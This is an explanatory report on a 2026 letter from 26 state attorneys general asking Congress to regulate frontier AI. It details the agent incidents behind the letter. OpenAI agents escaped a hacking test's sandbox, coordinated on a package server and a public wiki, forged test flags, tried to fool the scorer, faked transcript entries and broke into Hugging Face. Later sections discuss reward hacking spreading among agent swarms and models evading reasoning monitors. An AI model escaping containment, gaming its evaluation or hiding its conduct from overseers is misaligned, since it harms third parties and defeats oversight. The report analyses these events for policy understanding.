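# Washington Attorney General Nick Brown's Call for Congress to Check AI Development

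## The letter: who sent it, to whom, and what it asks

On 24 September 2026, Washington State Attorney General Nick Brown announced that he and 25 other attorneys general had asked Congress to regulate the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their letter, dated 23 September, went to House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader John Thune, both Republicans, and to House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries and Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, both Democrats. That summer, AI systems had escaped from closed test environments and gotten into other people's computers. The best-known case is the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by systems from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

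The attorneys general wrote that "unchecked AI endangers Americans" and could soon threaten the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security, according to Connecticut Daily Intel's newsletter *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), which quotes the letter at length. They said they were already working to hold the leading AI companies to account under state law, but that federal oversight was "urgently needed to prevent future disasters", as quoted in ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026).

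Brown, a Democrat, was elected attorney general in November 2024 and took office in January 2025. He had earlier served as the US attorney for western Washington, the chief federal prosecutor in that half of the state, and as general counsel to Governor Jay Inslee. Letitia James of New York, not Brown, led the coalition. Several signers issued their own press releases, which shared whole sentences.

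### What the office can do

A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer. The office represents the state in court and enforces its laws on consumer protection, personal data and competition. It can demand documents from a company, sue it, and settle on terms that change how the company does business. Voters elect the attorney general in most states, including Washington, so the holder is usually a politician as well as a lawyer.

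An attorney general has no power over Congress, so the letter has no legal force and its four recipients were free not to answer it. Its weight comes from who signed it and what they can do in their own states, which OpenAI had reason to know. In June 2026 a group of state attorneys general served the company with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents. It covered advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and chatbots' habit of flattering users, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Goddard quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (2026). On 24 August Steve Marshall of Alabama, who did not sign the September letter, opened his own investigation into OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, which the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

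Attorneys general turn to Congress because their own powers are limited. They can pursue a company for breaking their state's law, but they cannot tell a federal agency to test AI models. The Constitution also bars states from making treaties, so a state cannot make an agreement with China on how fast to build AI.

Letters of this kind are common. In the six weeks after this one, the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), the officials' professional body, listed two others to Congress, one on security funding for the Supreme Court and one on protecting children online. Each had 45 signers, according to the news list beside NAAG's *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban*, so this letter's 26 signers are a middling turnout.

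### How bipartisan the coalition was

The signers came from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa. Eight of the states are in the West: Washington, Oregon, California, Nevada, Arizona, New Mexico, Colorado and Hawaii. Seven are in the Northeast: Maine, Vermont, Massachusetts, Rhode Island, Connecticut, New York and New Jersey. The Midwest supplied Minnesota, Wisconsin, Michigan and Illinois, and the South, as the Census Bureau draws it, Delaware, Maryland, Virginia, North Carolina and Oklahoma. (The figure of 23 in the ABC News headline is a slip: the article names 23 states "in addition to New York".)

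Brown's office and the others all called the coalition bipartisan. Connecticut Daily Intel identified only one Republican among the signers, Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma. One Republican among 26 signers makes the coalition bipartisan, but only barely. The signers needed Republican leaders to act, since Republicans then controlled both chambers of Congress, but the tone of some signers was unlikely to win them over. William Tong of Connecticut, for example, used the occasion to call President Trump "worse than useless". Trump's administration had so far rejected federal AI regulation.

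Attorneys general have formed broader coalitions on AI before. In 2025 Brown and about 40 colleagues signed a letter opposing a ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General listed two Republicans, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and John Formella of New Hampshire, near the top of the signers. When the proposed ban returned that November, Brown and Raúl Labrador of Idaho, also a Republican, were among 36 attorneys general who objected, The Spokesman-Review reported. Skrmetti, Formella and Labrador did not sign the September 2026 letter. It also defended state AI laws, so that is unlikely to be why they didn't sign. The more likely reason is its new request for federal regulation, which a Republican White House opposed.

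Fifteen Republican attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, had written to Altman about the Hugging Face breach at the start of August, seven weeks before the coalition wrote to Congress. According to Knowles (2026), in *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*, they wrote of "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States". They told OpenAI to preserve its records, asked for internal communications and model logs, and demanded protection for employees who report harmful conduct. They also asked the company to stop the kind of cybersecurity testing that had led to the breach until it could show that it could contain its models. This is a blunter demand on one company than anything in the September list.

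Oklahoma is the only state on both letters. Across the two letters, attorneys general of both parties from 38 states formally raised concerns about the same breach within two months. The Republicans pressed the company under existing laws, while the coalition asked Congress for new ones.

### Four terms

The coalition's demands concern the most advanced AI systems, and four technical terms run through them.

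A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT. Older models stop being frontier models as better ones arrive, so a law that regulates frontier models has to set a threshold for which ones count.

An *AI agent* is a model that uses software tools to pursue an assigned goal over many steps, with little human direction. The model writes a command, the software around it runs the command and returns the result, and the model decides on the next command, sometimes hundreds of times. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act on its own output without a person, so a bad decision can lead to a break-in.

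The coalition traced the summer's incidents to *reinforcement learning*, which is training that rewards a model for reaching a goal and penalizes it for failing. The developer scores the model's attempts at many tasks and adjusts the model so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) summarizes the coalition's argument that rewards for success lead models to take "reckless measures" and that the industry has known this for years.

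If an agent gets the same score for solving a problem as for stealing the answer, training gives it no reason to prefer solving. But the summary overstates the case when it calls such behavior "a direct result" of the training, because developers can also score how an agent reached its goal and penalize any theft they detect.

*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The coalition treated it as something to head off in advance.

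### The demands

Kwame Raoul's office in Illinois published the coalition's conditions for any federal AI law as a list of five. Connecticut Daily Intel reported a sixth. In plain words:

1. The federal government should oversee safety testing, meaning trials that show whether a model can do dangerous things or behaves in dangerous ways. Experts in AI safety should lead the work and apply consistent benchmarks, so that one company's results are comparable with another's.
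2. When something goes wrong, the government should run the response by one uniform procedure and publish what it finds, so that the whole industry can learn from one company's accident.
3. Experienced people should make the critical safety decisions "unburdened by profit maximization".
4. The United States should cooperate with other countries to pace the advance of AI and to prevent harmful superintelligence.
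5. A federal law should not displace state AI laws, an effect that lawyers call preemption, and state officials should have full authority to enforce the federal rules.
6. The law should include safeguards against anticompetitive behavior.

Some of these demands are much more developed than others. The fifth is close to bill language, with one clause that preserves state law and another that lets attorneys general sue under the federal statute. The signers also have a direct stake in it, since it protects and expands their own powers. That doesn't make the demand wrong, but their interest is worth keeping in mind when weighing it.

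The request for oversight of testing has plenty of precedent. Keith Ellison of Minnesota pointed out that the government already regulates "everything from aircraft to aspirin". Regulators in those fields can keep a product off the market, but the list doesn't specify whether a federal AI tester could do the same or would only watch the tests and publish the scores. Most of the political fight over such a law will probably be about that choice.

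Freedom from profit pressure is the vaguest item. The phrase could equally mean a corporate governance rule that gives independent safety officers inside the companies the power to halt a project, or something close to a licensing system, in which public officials make that decision. Two members of Congress could therefore both endorse the wording and vote for opposite bills.

The wording on superintelligence has a similar gap, because it depends on the adjective "harmful". A narrow reading would let a company build a superintelligent system once it had shown the system to be safe. Someone who thinks safety can't be shown would read the same words as a ban.

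The letter's demand about competition addresses a practical problem, which is that safety measures can reduce competition. Expensive testing rules burden newcomers more than the largest companies. And if rival developers agree to slow down, they are coordinating their output, which competition law exists to police. Attorneys general enforce that law, and they have an interest in preventing companies from using safety as an excuse to form a cartel.

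### What Brown stressed

Each office chose which of these requests to emphasize to its own public. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General's release, *AG Brown and bipartisan coalition call on Congress to protect Americans*, opens with federal oversight and international cooperation, citing the "potentially catastrophic harms" of AI systems that escape human control. Drawing on the same release, the Seattle television station KIRO 7's *Wash. AG Nick Brown calls for checks on AI development from Congress* (2026) reports the requests for a standard incident response and for federal and international agreements to enforce the safety standards.

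Other states' releases ordered the points differently. The subheading of the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026) calls for no preemption of the states and full authority for attorneys general to enforce federal AI rules. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens with the point that AI companies should not be left to police themselves. In a release published by The Alpena News as *Attorney General Nessel calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026), Dana Nessel of Michigan asked for both federal oversight and room for the states to protect their residents.

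Brown also went further than most in describing the danger, saying that "inaction will lead to potentially existential risks," meaning risks that could end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. The coalition's letter quoted an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade above 10%, but the shared summary in the Illinois, Michigan and Minnesota releases mentions only finance, infrastructure and national security. Brown's description of the danger fits his demands, because a state can sue after a data breach, but an existential danger would have to be prevented by governments that can bind developers outside Washington State and outside the country. He said his state was working on stronger protections under its own laws but still needed "bipartisan leadership from Congress" to keep the technology under human control.

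## The incidents: AI agents that left their test environments

Brown's warning about AI systems that escape human control is based on a few incidents from the spring and summer of 2026. The Hugging Face breach is the best documented because the victim, the company responsible and outside investigators all published accounts of it.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and the datasets that developers use to train and test them. On 16 July the company announced that it had caught an intruder in part of its systems earlier that week. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder was an AI agent system acting on its own, and the log of its activity contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the attack or who was running it, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement.

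OpenAI at first thought it might be a victim. On 17 July its staff contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face recognized the credentials from its own investigation. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted that its models were responsible.

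The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can break into software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof of success. OpenAI ran the test with some of its usual safeguards off to see the most its models could do. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can now use, and a research prototype that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release. The prototype was responsible for most of the attack.

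The test environment had no direct internet connection, and agents could install software only through an internal package server. On 8 July some of them got through that server to the public internet. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the rest of the chronology. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. On 11 July the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Less than 13 hours after first running their own code on one of the company's machines, they had administrator-level access across several of its computing clusters. Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by cutting off their access.

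By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and took data from private datasets. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached the live service. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. The agents also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services.

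### Why the agents did it

In July, OpenAI said the models were looking for the test's solutions and had inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Five weeks later, outside investigators reached a different conclusion.

OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day as OpenAI's report.

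Some ExploitGym tasks were accidentally impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw the agent was supposed to use. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages on the package server. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the hardest 22% of tasks accounted for 93% of those discussed there. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything.

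The agents kept going after they obtained the flag. Their chains of thought show that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, see how they had obtained it, and fail them. They spent most of their remaining effort trying to fool the scorer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never turned on such a check, and the generated flags would have passed.

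METR's account of the motive is fairly credible because it draws on more than a thousand transcripts and fits what the agents did. For example, activity against Hugging Face fell off on 12 July partly because the break-in had turned up nothing useful about the scorer. But there was so much text that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which they described as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had faked, although the fakes METR spotted were all small trials.

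OpenAI also set the period under review and could remove nonpublic information from the published text. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the arrangement to a plane crash investigation in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). These limits matter less for understanding the agents' motive than for judging how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, which METR had agreed not to assess.

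### The figures in the letter

The attorneys general wrote that outside researchers had found a "swarm" of more than 1,200 OpenAI agents collaborating as early as May, Connecticut Daily Intel reported. Their statement combines two findings. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July, about 700 of which later attacked Hugging Face. METR didn't investigate May, which was outside the agreed period.

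The May date comes from OpenAI. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the package server asking others to upload it. By the next day other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July after discovering that agents had compromised it, and three days later agents set up a new board by a different method. So the collaboration started in May, but the figure of 1,200 is from July. OpenAI trained the research prototype while the earlier board was running, so the model may have picked up the habit there.

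An "agent" in these counts is one running copy of a model, working on one task. The 700 attackers were all copies of two models.

Two smaller points in the coalition's account also need correcting. Several signers said that Hugging Face reported on 16 July that it "was being attacked", but the attack had ended three days earlier. The attorneys general also accused OpenAI of downplaying the breach by first describing it as a few agents going "to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". The quoted words are OpenAI's, but its statement gave no number of agents and called the breach an unprecedented cyber incident. OpenAI left out the scale, which it may not yet have known, but it did not present the breach as minor.

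### The German wiki and the other companies

The coalition's second case involves DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. Seetharaman and Satter (2026) reported for Reuters on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits there, starting in May. A group of independent researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, discovered the activity. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

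The agents used the wiki to share test answers, ways to cheat and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, one agent posted the address of a backup page. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, the agents gave themselves 3,700 different names in their posts and called themselves a "swarm" in three posts.

About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, though anyone can pick a username. Server logs also pointed to cloud infrastructure that OpenAI sometimes uses, and on 5 September OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident". The attorneys general were right that OpenAI disclosed the episode only after news reports. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks. Nolan found that OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report,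 but the Commission would not say when it arrived.

Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, said the agents' attempts to tamper with the site amounted to a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disagreed. On 9 September, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman, 2026) reported similar unsanctioned messages on more than ten other websites.

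The wiki matters to the coalition's argument because it weakens the most comforting explanation of the Hugging Face breach, that a model told to hack will sometimes hack the wrong thing. OpenAI's own report also weakens that explanation. On 8 May, an agent tried to compromise the package server because it couldn't open some files for a spreadsheet task. Four days later, the agent that wrote the first request on the server was looking for a protein database.

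The coalition also cited Anthropic and Meta, which Kwame Raoul's office in Illinois said had acknowledged that their agents "entered the open web and performed dangerous and unlawful actions". The claim about Anthropic has support from outside the coalition. In late July, The Decoder reported that, according to METR, Anthropic had disclosed cases of agents escaping closed environments to cheat on tasks.

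The claims about Meta and at least one Chinese laboratory are much harder to assess. The signers' summaries give no dates or damage for Meta's case, and Connecticut Daily Intel's account of the letter doesn't name the Chinese laboratory. Both claims are plausible, since METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, but they deserve little weight until more details are available, especially in a letter asking Congress to legislate.

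### Three meanings of escaping control

People use "escaping human control" for at least three things: an agent leaving its test environment, an agent acting against its instructions while people can still stop it, and an agent putting itself permanently beyond anyone's power to stop. People who warn about human extinction usually mean the third.

The agents in the Hugging Face breach left their test environment and acted against their instructions. METR found that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

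The loss of control was temporary. Hugging Face shut the agents out, and by 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the prototype. But people have to know about a problem to stop it, and for about a week nobody at OpenAI knew. Many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped early on 12 July because their runs all ended at once. METR couldn't establish why. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents built on another unreleased model found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package server. The clean-up the next day included removing 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

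The wiki agents also acted without permission while people could still stop them. Their activity ended abruptly after visits to the site from addresses tied to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that staff had stepped in. These agents may not have broken out of a test environment, however. OpenAI gave some training runs controlled access to the web, so an agent could have reached a public wiki by a permitted route and then misused it.

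The Anthropic cases that METR mentioned involved agents leaving a test environment. If the coalition's description is right, Meta's agents got onto the open web and did things there that they shouldn't have. The Chinese case can't be classified without more detail. None of the accounts describes a lasting loss of control.

How worrying that third meaning is depends partly on the agents' motives. Agents trying to pass a test are less alarming than agents trying to stay free, and in the cases METR saw, the agents that planned to alter their transcripts were trying to trick the scorer, not people. But pursuing a narrow goal still led to concealment, recruitment and a multi-day attack on a stranger. METR didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

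Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the breach "a major warning shot" in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, and thought it might be the last one. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* treats the breach as less remarkable, arguing that the agents' moves were familiar and only their speed and autonomy were new. That is a fair description of the break-in, but it omits the strangest part, which is that hundreds of agents organized themselves to carry it out even though OpenAI had tried to isolate them from one another.

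### Did OpenAI fail to monitor agents whose abilities it knew?

Dana Nessel's office in Michigan said OpenAI knew what its agents could do and "failed to monitor their activity or stop their exploits", according to The Alpena News.

OpenAI certainly had reason to know. It was running a test of hacking ability, and its own report lists a series of warnings before the attack:

- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access.
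- On 27 June a security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.
- On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked the server out, responders discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and tightened access.
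- On 7 July the hacking tests resumed. Agents were on the public internet again the next day.

"Failed to monitor" is less accurate, because monitoring tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The bigger failure was how people responded to the early warnings. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the report as showing that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

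The monitoring did fail during the attack. As Forlini noted, nothing alerted the researchers running the test. OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, which makes it harder to excuse running the test without them. Connecticut Daily Intel's paraphrase of the letter, that OpenAI failed to "adequately monitor" the agents, is the version the evidence supports.

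Nearly all of that evidence comes from OpenAI, so the full record could be worse. In a letter to the company on 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI staffer who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The senator asked for a list of these incidents and an explanation of how OpenAI had missed nearly 20,000 messages on public websites.

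### Would a person have committed a crime?

The signers differed in how confidently they said the agents' acts would have been a crime if a person had committed them. The Oregon Department of Justice said they would have been, while the Illinois Attorney General said they "would have likely constituted criminal conduct".

The claim is hard to fault for the Hugging Face breach. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally enter a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Finding someone's password in a public dataset doesn't give a person permission to use it. The law doesn't require malice either. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported, but a human hacker couldn't rely on that as a defense. "Likely" is still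 the better word, since a court would have to decide. The claim is much weaker for the wiki, because the site invited the public to edit its pages.

Criminal law is hard to apply to these incidents. Most serious crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent or knowledge. That state of mind must belong to a person or a company, so a prosecutor can't charge an AI agent, which is neither.

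METR's transcripts contain written reasoning that describes the attack as wrong, followed by a decision to join it. From a human suspect, such text would be valuable evidence of intent. But a model produces it because training made that text likely, and courts have no settled way to decide whether it expresses intent in the legal sense. Even if they decided that it did, they would still have no defendant.

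The people at OpenAI don't fit well as defendants either. They told the agents to break into practice targets inside a closed environment, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone there wanted an attack on Hugging Face. Restarting the tests on 7 July may have been careless or even reckless, but the federal law punishes some reckless damage only when it follows an intentional break-in. A company can generally be guilty of a crime only if one of its employees committed it, and software doesn't count as an employee.

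Comparing the agent to a human hacker conveys how serious the act was but does little to establish who could be guilty of it. Civil law fits better because a negligence claim depends on whether a company took reasonable care, and the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone, human or machine, intended the harm.

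## The argument that AI companies cannot police themselves

A negligence suit comes after the damage, and the coalition wanted rules that apply beforehand because its members doubted that the companies would fix the problem themselves. Dan Rayfield, Oregon's attorney general, complained that AI companies are "largely policing themselves", in the words of the Oregon Department of Justice release. The coalition's central claim, quoted by Connecticut Daily Intel, was more qualified. The coalition conceded that the companies "may have the capacity to prevent these harms on their own" but predicted that their incentives would keep them from acting quickly or effectively enough.

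Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. AI agents have already done harm that would be unlawful if people did it.
2. The way companies train agents makes more such harm likely.
3. The companies may be able to prevent it, but their incentives make timely action unlikely.
4. The harm could be catastrophic.
5. Congress should therefore regulate the development of advanced AI.

The last step also assumes that Congress can write a law that works better than the companies policing themselves. The coalition gave little argument for this.

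### The harm so far

Someone can accept the facts of the Hugging Face breach and still think the first premise is weak. The agents didn't tamper with any public model or dataset, and the wiki they took over had almost no human editors. Human criminals do worse every day. If this is the worst that AI agents have done, Congress could safely wait.

The better answer to this concerns how often agents slip out of control. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told the state attorney general's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A complaint gives only one side, and "lost control" could cover some trivial episodes. But even if most were trivial, the July breach was not an isolated event. The small harms matter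 mostly as a sign of what could come next, which depends on why the agents misbehaved.

### How training can favor theft

The coalition blamed reinforcement learning. To see why, suppose a developer has an agent make 1,000 attempts at hard programming problems. Honest work succeeds 30% of the time and stealing the answer from another computer succeeds 90%, but the agent steals in only 1% of its attempts. The developer then trains the agent to imitate only the attempts that ended in a right answer.

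The agent succeeds in 297 of its 990 honest attempts and 9 of its 10 thefts. Thefts are 1% of the attempts but about 3% of the successes (9 of 306), so the retrained agent steals about 3% of the time. Nobody told the agent to steal, but theft succeeds three times as often as honest work, so each round of training triples the odds of theft. After five rounds, the agent steals in about 71% of its attempts.

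The obvious fix is to have a monitor look for thefts and discard them too. If the monitor catches half of them, stealing still succeeds undetected 45% of the time, against 30% for honest work, so theft keeps spreading, only more slowly. To make it shrink, the monitor has to catch more than two-thirds. Impossible problems are worse because honest work never succeeds on them. The only successes left to learn from are the thefts the monitor missed, so the agent learns to steal without getting caught.

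Real training methods are more complicated, but the pressure is the same. The example also fits the July breach fairly well, since the agents stuck on impossible tasks were the ones that went looking for ways to cheat. (ExploitGym was a test, so its broken tasks didn't train the models. Any such habit would have come from earlier training.)

### Can better training fix it?

The example leaves out that developers also train models on how to behave. If that training works well enough, the second premise fails.

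Some recent results are encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic experimented on older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, then put the model itself into fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Its misbehavior on that test fell to about zero. Giving advice is quite different from being tempted, so the model had learned something more general than a list of right answers. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores, but the model did no better in separate audits.

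OpenAI's results for its GPT-6.2 models, published in November 2026 in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, are more mixed. Compared with the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the models scored about the same on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, the result most relevant to the coalition's complaint. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent greatly reduced these omissions. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was in a test and, in some trials, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes the good scores somewhat less reassuring, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

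The most worrying evidence is that cheating can spread through groups of AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), by Sumer Vaid, reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after they were shown a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. Showing them that the cheat had been rejected did little to prevent cheating, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

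Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He made this summary judgment in a statement of research priorities, without presenting an experiment or figures to support it. It still deserves attention because the team studies the inner workings of Anthropic's own models and has little reason to disparage the company's training.

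Vaid's experiments most closely resemble what happened in July, when agents followed one another into the attack. The encouraging results from Anthropic and OpenAI come from fictional dilemmas and simulated office work. A model could pass those tests without gaming them and still go along with a few hundred copies of itself. The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the coalition's second premise. Training that rewards results makes harmful shortcuts likely unless developers work against them, and their methods for doing so are unreliable.

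### What the companies have to gain by waiting

The third premise is that competition can make safety work unprofitable for a company even when the work benefits the public. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a month of extra safety work would cost a company $200 million in business lost to rivals, and would remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage to other people. On average, the work saves the public $500 million. But if the company expects to pay for only a fifth of any damage, the work saves the company just $100 million, less than it costs. Even managers who aren't reckless can therefore have a financial reason to skip it.

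Companies also have reputations, worried employees and large customers, and their conduct since July has been better than the argument predicts. OpenAI let outside investigators read the agents' transcripts and published a report listing its own missed warnings. In October it announced in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The same month, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belong to US government agencies. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

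OpenAI and Anthropic have both been slow to detect or disclose problems. The coalition's charge that OpenAI first understated the breach is only partly right, but the company said nothing publicly about the wiki until after the news reports. Its new monitoring also came late. OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs at all when two outside researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, began testing its internal monitoring. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site in July, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

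California's complaint is harsher. Smalley quotes its claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. If a court agrees, it will be hard to argue for relying on voluntary disclosure.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Two departures are weak evidence about companies of this size, and people who resign in protest don't represent employees as a whole. Robinson's criticism is more relevant to self-policing than Coxon's because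 he was in charge of what OpenAI told the public about safety.

The third premise has a harder problem. The Illinois Attorney General says the industry has known about this kind of agent behavior for years. Either the companies could have stopped it and didn't bother, or they didn't know how. The coalition's argument about incentives depends on the first explanation, but its members also quoted Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who wrote, "We do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence."

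Both explanations can be true because they apply to different problems. OpenAI could have kept the test off the internet in July and stopped it when an alert went off, and incentives may well explain why it didn't. Making a superintelligent system reliably pursue the right goals is an unsolved research problem, and no change in incentives will solve it by itself. But better incentives could stop a company from building such a system before anyone has solved that problem.

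President Trump, by contrast, has taken the view that AI companies can police themselves. In early October, the companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework he had laid out, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

### When executives ask for regulation

The coalition supported its argument with statements from the AI industry. The Alpena News reports that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer had asked for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation". KIRO 7 notes that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head OpenAI and Anthropic, have both called for federal rules. The coalition also quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that "scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety".

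People usually give more credit to a statement that goes against the speaker's interest, but it isn't obvious that AI companies' calls for regulation do. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Costly rules burden newcomers most, and a national rule might also replace stricter state ones, which is what the attorneys general least want. A company risks nothing by asking for regulation in general until it supports a particular bill with real penalties.

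The quotations aren't equally useful to the coalition either. Pachocki's sentence doesn't mention the law, and OpenAI could follow it without a regulator. The global affairs officer's wording is much more specific, because "mandatory" excludes a voluntary framework like the president's. "Capability-based" rules would apply to the most capable models, which the largest companies build, so they would burden newcomers less than rules for everyone, which partly answers Stigler's objection.

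The calls for regulation are weak evidence about how dangerous AI is, but better evidence for the premise about incentives. A company that would like to slow down but fears that its rivals won't has good reason to ask for a rule that binds them all, which it wouldn't need if it could slow down alone without losing much.

### How bad it could get

Hubinger wrote in September that he puts the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The two views are consistent if nearly all the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet. Together, they give lawmakers a reason to regulate what companies build next, but little reason to take today's products off the market.

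The figure is a personal judgment. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a sound way to produce such numbers. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but humanity has never gone extinct and there is no accepted theory of how an AI would cause it, so forecasters rely on intuition. These intuitions also vary. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5%, with no ten-year limit.

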